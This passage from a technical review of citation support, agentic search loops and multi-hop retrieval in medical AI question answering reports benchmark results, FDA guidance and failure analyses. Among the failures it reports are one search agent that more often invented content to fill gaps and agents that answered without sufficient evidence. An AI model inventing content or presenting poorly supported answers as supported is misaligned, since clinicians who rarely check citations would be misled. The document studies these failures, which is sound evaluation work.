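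The overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of the questions that the researchers rated as high-risk (those where a poor answer could do the most harm), compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

When a model graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, their accuracy was unrelated to how well their sources supported them. A statement can be true even if the cited page never mentions it, and a faithful summary of a poor page can be wrong. A hospital that wants accurate, well-supported answers therefore has to measure accuracy and support separately.

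#### Asking for exact quotes

Google's overviews cite whole web pages. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do better when they must quote the text that supports each claim. With a model's help, they wrote 222 questions from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and they gave 14 models the same guideline sections for each question. The sections nearly always contained the answer, which made the test easy. A program checked whether each quote appeared in the guideline, and a judge model decided whether it supported the claim. The table gives percentages of each model's claims.

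| Model | Has an exact quote | Quote supports it at least partly | Quote supports it fully | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

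Small models often left out the quote or miscopied it. Larger ones copied accurately but quoted too little. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 whose quotes did not fully support them, 347 added a detail missing from the quote, like the 12 weeks in the aspirin sentence. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. Quotes that contradicted the claim were very rare for every model.

For the last column, the judge searched the guideline sections the model had read for words that would support the missing details. It usually found them, so most of these claims agreed with the guideline, but the model had chosen quotes that didn't fully support them. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences are harder to support fully, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that quotes must support every point helped most of them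 but did not close the gap.

Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other. This gives some support to the ranking of the models, though a check by people outside the team would have been stronger.

#### Experts and automated judges at TREC

BioGen is a biomedical track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports the track's latest results. Teams answered 30 questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Each answer could have up to 250 words, and each sentence could cite up to three sources from a fixed set of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts. Experts fully assessed 17 of the submitted systems,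 and a Llama model also judged their citations.

This table shows six of the 17. A reference counted as on topic if it supported, contradicted or was otherwise relevant to the answer.

| Team and model | References on topic (%) | Citations that support the sentence, experts (%) | Same, automated judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 97.4 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2 | 85.5 | 96.7 |
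| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 | 94.8 | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| GEHC | 74.0 | 51.7 | 94.4 |
| Organisers' baseline | 67.8 | 45.0 | 77.8 |
| uniud, Llama 8B | 73.5 | 29.4 | 77.2 |

A doctor skimming a reference list would miss the gap between the first two columns of figures. Nearly three quarters of the last system's references were on the topic, but fewer than a third of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Experts still judged 97% of its answers acceptable, meaning that they answered the question at least partly.

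A system can also have high precision and still leave sentences unsupported. The Amsterdam system had the best precision in the table, but about a quarter of its sentences had no supporting citation.

The automated judge gave all 17 systems a higher support rate than the experts did, by 6 to 48 percentage points. It rated the GEHC and GPT-5 systems as practically equal, whereas the experts put them 18 points apart. This may be because the judge accepted abstracts that were merely on the topic. The classifier used on Google's overviews tended to err the other way. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human coders, the humans saw support and the classifier did not. A support rate from an automated judge therefore means little until people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

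In BioGen's other task, systems received finished answer sentences and had to find abstracts that supported or contradicted them. Even the best system was right about only 8% of the abstracts it labelled as contradicting. A reference list from such a system will contain the studies that agree with the answer, and the doctor may never learn that others disagree.

### Whether the model relied on the source

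That BioGen task also shows why a supporting reference is poor evidence that a system relied on it. People had approved the sentences a year earlier, and the systems found new references for them afterwards. Experts judged that 68% of the references from the two best systems fully or partly supported their sentences, though none had been used to write them. A medical assistant can likewise recall a dose from training and then find a reference that supports it.

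To test whether a model relies on a source, a developer could change the source and ask the question again. If the retrieved label gives 500 mg and the developer edits it to 250 mg, a model that relies on the label should change its answer. An answer that stays at 500 mg must have come from somewhere else, most likely the model's weights. None of the support scores above includes such a test. A matched comparison gives weaker evidence. For example, GPT-4o called a normal prolactin level abnormal only after reading a passage with a different limit.

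Models can also use evidence without naming it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models 365 real laboratory reports, with little other information, and scored each step of their reasoning. On average, the models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant clinical information, 37% for applying the right rule to the patient, and 17% for stating that rule and naming a source for it. Every model scored higher on applying rules than on stating and sourcing them. The materials were in Chinese, and physicians disagreed with one another most about whether a model had applied a rule correctly.

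### What readers do with citations

Poor support matters more because readers usually don't check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people using several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

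In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of citations more directly by showing participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have been the cause, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

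Neither study observed doctors at work, and direct measurements of how often doctors open cited sources are hard to find. Doctors have more reason to check sources than most chatbot users and are better able to judge a paper, but they are often short of time. A full quote beside each claim would save time, because the doctor could compare the two without opening the source. This only helps if the quote supports the whole claim, and the best model in the test of exact quotes provided such a quote for fewer than four in five claims.

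### What the US guidance expects of the doctor

A 2016 US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets them. Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

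To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- identify the sources and make them available, for example a clinical guideline with its date or version
- describe in plain language how they built and validated the software
- show information about the patient, including what is missing or unexpected
- put the most important information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is. It warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases when there is no time to consider anything else. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the agency did not explain which decisions count as time-critical.

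The FDA does not intend to regulate software that suggests a specific approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if it meets the other criteria. A similar tool for emergency treatment of a serious infection could count as a device because the doctor would have little time to review its sources. A version that advised the kidney patient directly would also meet the definition of a device.

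The recommendations for the fourth criterion do not include a test of whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. A developer could give the title and date of a real guideline for every answer even if the cited passages supported only part of the advice. The doctor would then have to find the unsupported part, and chatbot users seldom do that kind of checking. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper does not change the January guidance.

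## How agents chain searches and reasoning steps

An agentic system may run several searches before it answers, with the model choosing each query based on what earlier searches returned. This lets the agent recover from a poor first search, but an early mistake can also misdirect later steps. A doctor who opens a citation in the answer sees only the end of this process.

### The loop

Most agentic systems follow some version of this procedure:

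1. Read the question and work out what the answer has to settle, including details that restrict it, such as the patient's kidney function.
2. Decide whether to search. If the model's own knowledge seems sufficient, go to step 7.
3. Write one or more queries.
4. Run the searches and read the results.
5. Update the notes, or simply add the new passages to the old ones.
6. Judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, identify what is missing and go back to step 3.
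7. Write the answer.

Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, express steps 3 to 6 in two lines, given here with slightly simpler symbols:

$$C_t=C_{t-1}\cup D_t$$

$$(s_t,\;g_t,\;Q_{t+1})=\text{model}(S,\;Q_t,\;C_t)$$

In each round, the system searches with the current queries and adds the new passages to the evidence. The model then reads the queries, the evidence and a structured summary of the question. It returns a verdict on whether the evidence is sufficient, a description of what is missing, and the queries for the next round. The loop ends when the evidence is judged sufficient, when the model has no more queries, or when it reaches a limit, which Huang and colleagues set at two rounds.

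The model itself judges whether it has enough evidence, and no program checks that judgment against the medical facts. The agent can therefore stop with too little evidence or continue when it already has enough.

### A patient with pneumonia

Huang and colleagues trace how their system answers a MedQA question. On his seventh day in hospital after a stroke, a 62-year-old man develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus, and an X-ray shows a new abnormality in his right lung. The system must choose the most likely cause from *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, *Haemophilus influenzae* and *Staphylococcus aureus*.

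| Step | What the system produced |
|---|---|
| Read the question | The task is to find the cause of an infection. The patient is 62, on hospital day 7, and may have inhaled food or fluid after his stroke. |
| First query | The likeliest organism in pneumonia on hospital day 7 after a stroke |
| First results | Stroke patients often inhale food or fluid, and causes of the resulting pneumonia include streptococci. |
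| First verdict | Insufficient, because nothing links the cause to the length of the hospital stay |
| Second query | The likeliest cause of pneumonia caught in hospital, compared with pneumonia caught outside |
| Second results | Pneumonia that starts at least 48 hours after admission counts as hospital-acquired. From day 5, common causes include *S. aureus* and *Pseudomonas*. |
| Second verdict | Sufficient |
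| Answer | *S. aureus*, which is correct |

With a single search, the same model retrieved passages about pneumonia caught outside hospital and chose *S. pneumoniae*. The agent did better because it identified what was missing from its first results.

The four answer options also helped, because they excluded *Pseudomonas*, which the decisive passage names too. A doctor asking about a real patient would have no such list, and the same evidence would leave her with at least two microbes to treat. Huang and colleagues chose this case to show their system succeeding, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often it works.

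### Three ways to choose the next search

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* presents i-MedRAG, a method in which the model writes follow-up questions after reading the answers to its earlier ones. For one MedQA question that described a drug without naming it, a single search found nothing useful. GPT-3.5 used follow-up queries to identify the drug and its mechanism, then asked about its side effects, especially hearing loss. i-MedRAG has no step for judging whether it has enough information to answer, and the version that Huang and colleagues tested always ran three rounds.

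*From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MA-RAG, a system that searches when a model's answers to the same question disagree. The model first writes eight answers without any documents. If all eight agree, the system stops. Otherwise the model lists the conflicts between them and writes four queries about those conflicts, and the system retrieves two passages for each query. A small trained classifier scores the eight answers. In the next round, the model sees the answers in order of score, together with the new passages, and writes eight more. The process can run for up to eight rounds, after which the system takes a majority vote.

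In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a patient was hoarse after thyroid surgery, and the task was to name the embryonic structure that gives rise to the damaged nerve. One answer was the third and fourth pharyngeal arches, and another was the first. Both were wrong, since the nerve comes from the sixth arch. But because the answers differed, the system searched for the arch that forms the nerve.

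SEMA-RAG, the system in the pneumonia case, divides the work among three roles. An interpreter turns the question into a summary and a first query, an explorer runs the search loop, and an arbiter sorts the evidence into a short report and answers from it. All three are the same language model with different prompts.

Huang and colleagues compared SEMA-RAG with i-MedRAG and with Xiong and colleagues' single-search toolkit. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five question sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, BioASQ and the medical part of MMLU.

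| Base model | No documents | One search | i-MedRAG | SEMA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 79.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 53.1 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 63.8 |

SEMA-RAG beat a single search by an average of 6.8 points. i-MedRAG did no better than a single search overall, so searching several times was not enough. Some of the baselines look weak. Without documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 65.1% on MedQA, less than the 67.2% that Kim and colleagues measured for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini's low score left unusual room for improvement.

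Wu and colleagues tested MA-RAG with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on seven sets of exam and specialist questions. MA-RAG averaged 62.2%, compared with 56.8% after one search and 55.4% without documents. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, it scored 22.2%, compared with 17.3% after one search. FLARE, which searches when the model has low confidence in its next sentence, averaged only 56.1%.

### When the simpler system gets the same resources

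Besides searching differently, an agentic system usually calls the model more often than single-pass RAG does, may write several answers, and often has longer instructions. Any of these other differences could raise its score.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 77.1% on MedQA with an ordinary single-search system and 90.0% with the full SEMA-RAG. When Huang and colleagues limited SEMA-RAG to one search but kept its interpreter and arbiter, the score was 83.6%. About half of the gain therefore came from better handling of the question and the evidence, and the rest from the second round of searching.

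The PubMedQA results also suggest that SEMA-RAG can help without finding the right study. Huang and colleagues searched only textbooks and StatPearls, which do not contain the abstracts that PubMedQA asks about. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59.2% with SEMA-RAG, up from 38.4% without documents. The textbooks may have supplied useful background, but the extra reasoning steps could also have improved the model's guesses.

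Wu and colleagues' tests separate the sources of MA-RAG's gain more precisely. All scores are averages over the seven sets with Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer, no documents | 55.4 |
| Eight answers, revised over several rounds, no documents | 58.7 |
| The same, with one fixed search at the start | 59.8 |
| The same, with new searches after each disagreement | 60.6 |
| The same, with new searches and ranked answers (full MA-RAG) | 62.2 |

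Nearly half of the 6.8-point gain came from revising answers without any documents. Replacing one fixed search with repeated searches added 0.8 points when Wu and colleagues gave each question set equal weight, although the sets range from 125 to 4,183 questions. If every question counts equally, one fixed search comes out about 0.4 points ahead. It did better on MedMCQA, which supplies more than half of the questions, while repeated searches did better on MedQA and MedXpertQA. Combining the fixed search with the repeated ones gave 61.5% without any ranking, better than either alone.

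A plain agent loop can also lower accuracy. In *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedQA fell from 84% to 79% with ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. After training to run such a loop, the same model reached 87%. Small models may need such training before they can use an agent loop well.

The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from outside medicine. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline to which they had added a router that decides whether to search, a rewriter for the query and a reranker for the results. The data were financial questions, general-knowledge questions, claims to check against Wikipedia and posts from an English grammar forum. The researchers scored searches from 0 to 100, with higher scores when relevant documents appeared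 nearer the top.

The agent was better than the pipeline at rewriting queries, averaging 55.6 against 52.8, but worse at refining a list of results. On the financial questions and the grammar forum, the pipeline with rewriting and reranking averaged 49.5, the agent 43.9, and a plain search 45.5. The agent could search again if its results were poor, but this did not make up for its lack of a reranker. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving agents one. They did not directly compare the two systems' final answers, so their results concern search quality.

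Splitting the work among several agents raises a similar question. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs the same number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) for their reasoning. Single agents did as well or better on questions that need several linked facts. The paper gives a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents pass to one another, which they derive from *C*. Then

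$$I(Y;C)\;\ge\;I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. In SEMA-RAG, for example, the explorer sees the interpreter's summary and never the original question. If the summary had left out "hospital day 7", the explorer would have had no reason to ask about the length of the stay.

The inequality covers what information is available, though, not how well a model uses it. Irrelevant passages often mislead models, so a summary that removes them may help even if it also loses some useful information. SEMA-RAG's arbiter seems to help in this way, since removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's MedQA score by 3.5 points.

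Repeated search looks much more valuable when the first search is very poor. *AgenticRAG* (2026), a paper on searching company documents, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document requires reasoning. A single search ranked the right document first 8.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the agent. On questions about companies' financial filings, the agent answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% it reached when given the right evidence. Medical exam questions leave far less room for improvement because models already know many of the answers.

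Some published gains may also come from random variation between runs. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that the papers behind several popular multi-stage methods report gains from single runs. Wu and colleagues ran MA-RAG four times on four of their sets, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so its lead of several points over other search systems is unlikely to be due to chance.

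### Cost and delay

Huang and colleagues measured the average cost of answering one MedQA question with DeepSeek-V3.1.

| System | Model calls | Searches | Seconds | Tokens | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 714 | 77.5 |
| One search | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2,265 | 77.1 |
| i-MedRAG | 3.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 21,517 | 74.8 |
| SEMA-RAG | 4.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 19,488 | 90.0 |

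SEMA-RAG took three times as long as one search and used nearly nine times as many tokens, or roughly 134,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. A question that needs one round takes four model calls and one search, while one that needs two rounds takes five calls and up to four searches. The average numbers of calls and searches are consistent with the system going on to a second round for about 80% of questions.

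On MedXpertQA, MA-RAG took 70.7 seconds per question, compared with 5.6 seconds for a single answer from memory, and generated about 25 times as many tokens. Most of the increase came from writing eight answers per round. Sampling 20 answers from memory and taking a vote used nearly as many tokens but gave no gain, so the extra computing was useful only in combination with the other parts of the system. These times depend on the hardware, and the two studies' figures are not comparable with each other.

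In Ferrazzi and colleagues' tests outside medicine, the agent used on average 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the fixed pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. *AgenticRAG* used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on the financial filings. A ten-second wait would matter little to a doctor checking a dose at her desk, but a minute or more might be too long in an emergency, when she could ask a colleague or look at the drug label instead.

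### Where the steps go wrong

Searching in steps allows some failures that a single search cannot have. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often several of them occur in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. Two agents attempted about 400 difficult web-search tasks, none chosen for being medical, and GPT-5 labeled the errors in each record of an agent's steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks with each error across all four sets of tasks, and a task could have more than one error.

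| Error | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before it had enough evidence | 4 | 43 |
| Wrote vague or repetitive queries | 20 | 17 |
| Read only the search engine's short extracts | 8 | 9 |
| Overlooked evidence it had already found | 12 | 1 |
| Kept following an irrelevant trail | 6 | 1 |
| None of these | 49 | 28 |

The two models fail in different ways, so a hospital cannot assume that one agent's weaknesses will appear in another. The rates would also differ in medicine, where a system often searches a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web.

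#### Stopping too early

In one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 and answered 41 of the 100 correctly, so it must have got some right without the evidence it needed, either from memory or by guessing. A reader could not tell these answers from well-supported ones.

Huang and colleagues describe a question about a patient with septic shock, in which a laboratory clue pointed to a Gram-negative bacterium. The explorer found passages confirming that the bacterium was Gram-negative and judged the evidence sufficient, but two of the four options were Gram-negative, and the arbiter chose the wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, letting the loop stop only when the evidence supports one option and rules out the others. For a doctor's open-ended question, the model would first have to list the plausible alternatives itself.

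#### Searching needlessly, or not at all

An agent that searches when it could answer correctly without searching wastes time and risks retrieving irrelevant passages that lead it to a wrong answer, as in the matched comparisons. Even when the first search was inadequate, a poor repeat search adds little. When the agent searched again in Ferrazzi and colleagues' tests, 53% of the documents it retrieved were ones it had already retrieved.

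An agent may also fail to search when it should, which may be harder to notice. Ferrazzi and colleagues also tested whether the agent searched when a query fell within the scope of its documents and refrained when it didn't. It was almost perfect on finance and grammar but did badly on the Wikipedia claims. Their figures suggest that it searched too little on those claims, although they attribute the result to needless searching. The agent searched for only 49% of the claims that called for it, and its combined score implies that it searched for only about 17 of the 500 queries that did not. It seems to have judged many of the claims from memory. A medical agent that did the same would answer those questions as a closed-book model does.

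#### A wrong first guess

Kim and colleagues' rewritten query for a child with ehrlichiosis went wrong because it started from a diagnosis of parvovirus. An agent can repeat that mistake over several rounds if it then searches for treatments for the wrong disease instead of checking the diagnosis.

The agent in Ferrazzi and colleagues' tests searched again only about 10% of the time, and they conclude that a model seldom reconsiders a decision. MA-RAG partly addresses this by drawing its queries from rival answers. If one of eight answers proposes ehrlichiosis, that can prompt a search for it, but if none does, MA-RAG is no more likely than any other system to look for it.

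#### Drifting from the question

An agent can also drift from the user's question. Yu and colleagues found this in 51 of 100 research reports from one agent and 7 of 100 from another. The second agent more often invented content to fill gaps.

Drift can begin with a single query. Three judge models checked whether MA-RAG's queries reflected real disagreements among its answers. They passed 93% to 99% of query sets when the system wrote one query per round, and 83% to 85% when it wrote four, so about one in six of the four-query sets had at least one query about a disagreement that did not exist. But more queries also covered more of the real disagreements, and four per round gave the best average accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that their system's accuracy peaked at two or three rounds, and that further searching could bring in irrelevant material.

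#### Mistakes in the notes

Many agents condense what they have read into notes, and later steps may treat those notes as evidence. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BioMem*, tested A-MEM, a system that keeps notes on past cases and rewrites them as new information arrives. They used a language model to check each note against the original record. On an opioid overdose prediction task, the share of notes with unsupported content rose from 12% when first written to 44% at the end. On questions about drugs and diseases, it rose from 16% to 35%. In the overdose task, about 10% of notes that were never rewritten had unsupported content, compared with 80% of those rewritten at least five times.

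These rates probably overstate the risk within one short search, where an agent might revise its notes only two or three times. They also varied by task, and stayed below 2% on two tasks that used intensive-care records. But in the kidney case, a single misread blood result in the notes would be enough to make the later searches look for the wrong dose.

When there is room for the original text, keeping it avoids this problem. Li and colleagues compared A-MEM's notes with the full history on 325 questions about long health conversations. With the full history, the model gave perfect answers to 55 questions that it failed with the notes, and the reverse happened for 22.

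#### False agreement

When several roles or several sampled answers agree, the agreement can look like independent confirmation. But if they all come from one model, they share its gaps in knowledge. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability *q* each time, the probability that eight separate samples all give it is

$$P(\text{all eight agree on the wrong answer})=q^{8}$$

For *q* = 0.6, the chance that all the samples agree is about 2%, so MA-RAG will usually search. For *q* = 0.95 it is 66%, so the system will usually stop without searching. Agreement therefore shows how consistently the model gives an answer, which is a poor guide when the model has learned something wrong. After the first round the samples are also no longer independent, because the model reads its earlier answers before writing new ones.

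The published averages suggest that this happened often on MedXpertQA. MA-RAG retrieved an average of 13.7 passages per question, at eight passages per round of searching. A question that reached the limit of eight rounds would have needed at least seven rounds of searching, or 56 passages, so at most about a quarter of the questions can have reached it. The eight answers must have agreed on the other three quarters, but the system got only 22% of all questions right. All eight answers therefore seem to have agreed on the same wrong option for at least half of the questions.

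## Questions whose evidence is split across documents

A multi-hop question takes two or more linked facts to answer, often from different documents. For example, finding the kidney patient's dose takes her creatinine clearance from her hospital record and the dose for that clearance from the drug label. Researchers often ask questions with longer chains, in which each fact supplies the search term for the next.

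### From a disease to a gene to a drug

Fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva (FOP) is a rare disease in which muscle gradually turns to bone. A researcher looking for drugs to test against it might ask which approved drugs block the protein that is overactive in FOP. Identifying momelotinib as one answer requires combining three facts.

| Search | Fact it has to find | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
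| What causes FOP? | Mutations in the gene ACVR1 make its protein overactive | Genetics papers on FOP |
| Which drugs block ACVR1? | Momelotinib does | The drug's label |
| Has a regulator approved momelotinib? | The FDA did in 2023, for myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer | Approval records |

A single search with the researcher's wording would probably find the gene, since papers on FOP usually name it, but would probably miss momelotinib. The drug's label mentions ACVR1 but not FOP, so it shares little with the question beyond general words such as "drug" and "protein". The question doesn't contain ACVR1, the term that connects the two documents.

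The search would be more likely to return palovarotene, which the FDA approved for FOP itself in 2023. A passage about an approved drug for FOP looks like a very good match, but palovarotene is the wrong answer because it acts on a different protein.

An agent can find the name ACVR1 in its first results and then search for it. A single-pass system can search for ACVR1 only if it rewrites the query beforehand and the model already learned the gene in training.

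### Why the odds fall with each link

Suppose a question needs *n* passages, and a system finds each one with probability *r*, whether or not it finds the others. It finds two particular passages with probability *r* × *r*, and all *n* with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ found})=r^{\,n}$$

| Chance of finding each passage | Two passages | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
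| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

A search that finds each passage 80% of the time therefore finds all three for only about half of the questions. To find all three 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

Repeated searches raise *r*. If a system makes *m* independent attempts at each passage, its chance of finding that passage becomes

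$$r'=1-(1-r)^m$$

With two independent attempts at *r* = 0.8, the chance of finding each passage is 0.96, and the chance of finding all three rises from 0.51 to 0.88. Real searches gain less, because a second query in similar words tends to return many of the same documents. A new query is most useful when it includes something the agent has just learned, such as the name of the gene.

That dependence also means that the formula's assumption of independence fails. In a chain, the chance of finding the drug depends on whether the agent found the gene:

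$$P(\text{gene and drug})=P(\text{gene})\times P(\text{drug}\mid\text{gene})$$

Suppose an agent finds the gene for 90% of questions. It finds the drug 90% of the time when it has the gene's name and only 5% of the time when it doesn't. It therefore finds both for 81% of questions and the drug for 81.5%. Multiplying the overall rates for the gene and the drug, as if the two searches were independent, would give only 73% for both. Successes also cluster for other reasons. Every fact about a well-studied disease is fairly easy to find, and a review article may contain two links. If a system finds each of three passages for 80% of questions, it could find all three for anywhere between 40% and 80%, depending on how the successes overlap.

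The formula still describes the trend fairly well. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a search agent on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MuSiQue, each needing two to four linked facts. The agent answered 57% of the two-fact questions correctly, 51% of the three-fact questions and 29% of the four-fact questions. A constant 75% chance of success per fact would give 56%, 42% and 32%.

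### Right answers without the chain

A closed-book model can fail to recall a link in a chain of facts, but it can also give the right answer without following the chain. One worked example in Bajaber and Alliheedi (2026), *Evaluating Advanced Prompting on Gemini Flash for Multi-Hop Biomedical QA*, asks which chromosome carries the gene that causes DFNB1, a form of inherited deafness. The intended chain runs from DFNB1 to the gene GJB2 to chromosome 13. But texts about DFNB1 often give its chromosome next to its name, so a model can associate the two directly without using the gene. It would get full marks but be of little help to someone who needed the gene.

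In *BioHopR*, Kim, Abdulle and Wu (2025) tested models, without giving them documents, on 2,494 one-hop and 7,633 two-hop questions built from PrimeKG, a large database of links among diseases, drugs, proteins and symptoms. A two-hop question might ask for a side effect of a drug that treats type 2 diabetes. The linked one-hop question would name the drug and ask for one of its side effects.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 26.4% of the one-hop questions correctly and 9.5% of the two-hop questions, but got both right 4.9% of the time. So about half of its correct two-hop answers came with a wrong answer to the linked one-hop question. Some of these may be shortcuts or lucky guesses, since the questions have about 37 accepted answers on average, often including a common side effect such as nausea. Others may be legitimate, because many drugs treat type 2 diabetes and the model could have reasoned through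 a different one. Either way, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model knew the links.

The benchmark's best-known result is less reliable. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 37.9% on one-hop questions to 14.57% on two-hop questions, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also scored exactly 14.57% on two-hop questions. The two GPT-4o models also had identical scores on each of the 12 types of two-hop question. Kim, Abdulle and Wu suggest that the models share a reasoning ability, but a mistake in handling the results seems much more likely.

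Checking a system's reasoning path as well as its answer would resolve some of this uncertainty. *Beyond Reachability* (2026) does this for a system that reasons over linked facts, scoring whether its path is valid and whether its answer is right on BioHopR questions.

### MedHopQA

MedHopQA was a shared task at the BioCreative IX workshop in 2025, with questions about diseases, genes and chemicals and an emphasis on rare diseases. The organisers drew the questions from Wikipedia and scored 1,000 of them, hidden among about 10,000 so that teams could not tell which counted. One score, exact match, requires the short answer to equal the reference apart from small differences such as capitalisation. A second score accepts other wordings of the same concept.

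Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX*, describe the system that ranked second when they wrote, with an exact-match score of 0.84 and a concept score of 0.863. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier decides whether the question needs a chain. Questions that don't need one skip the next step, because a language model asked to split them may invent irrelevant sub-questions.
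2. A language model splits the remaining questions into sub-questions.
3. The system searches Google for the current sub-question together with the previous answer, adds the best-matching sentences from Wikipedia, and has o3-mini answer.
4. That answer goes into the next search, until no sub-questions remain.

One of the questions asks which chromosome contains the gene most often linked to hereditary haemochromatosis, an iron overload disorder, in people of Celtic descent. The first round should return the gene HFE, and the second should return chromosome 6. A wrong gene in the first round would probably lead to the wrong chromosome in the second.

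The system searched Wikipedia, the source of the questions, so the necessary passages always existed. This is easier than searching the research literature, where the linking fact may not appear in any document.

Closed-book systems scored lower. Bajaber and Alliheedi got an exact match of 0.434 from Gemini 2.0 Flash with a plain prompt. A longer prompt with a role, worked chains of reasoning and a threat to kidnap the model if it failed raised the score to 0.681. The systems that scored 0.681 and 0.84 used different models and prompts, so this is not a matched comparison.

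Exact match also measures formatting. Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi (2025), in *CaresAl at BioCreative IX Track 1*, trained Llama 3 8B on medical questions and scored at most 0.2 without retrieval. Their model often gave the right content in the wrong form, such as "Chr.2" for "Chromosome 2". After they changed the prompt and cleaned up the answers, an unofficial run scored 0.49. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their answers with the titles of Wikipedia articles, which raised exact match by 2.8 points but the concept score by only 0.4, so most of the exact-match gain came from wording.

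### Searching a graph of facts

PrimeKG is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. An entity is a single thing, such as a drug, a gene or a disease, with its own identifier and a list of its names. A typed relation is a link of a stated kind, usually with a direction, such as "inhibits" or "treats". Each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them:

$$(\text{momelotinib},\ \text{inhibits},\ \text{ACVR1})\qquad(\text{ACVR1},\ \text{associated with},\ \text{FOP})$$

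The two triples share ACVR1, so they form a path from the drug to the disease. A system that retrieves paths usually finds the entities named in the question and follows their relations for a fixed number of steps. It then ranks the paths, keeps a limited number and writes them as text for the language model.

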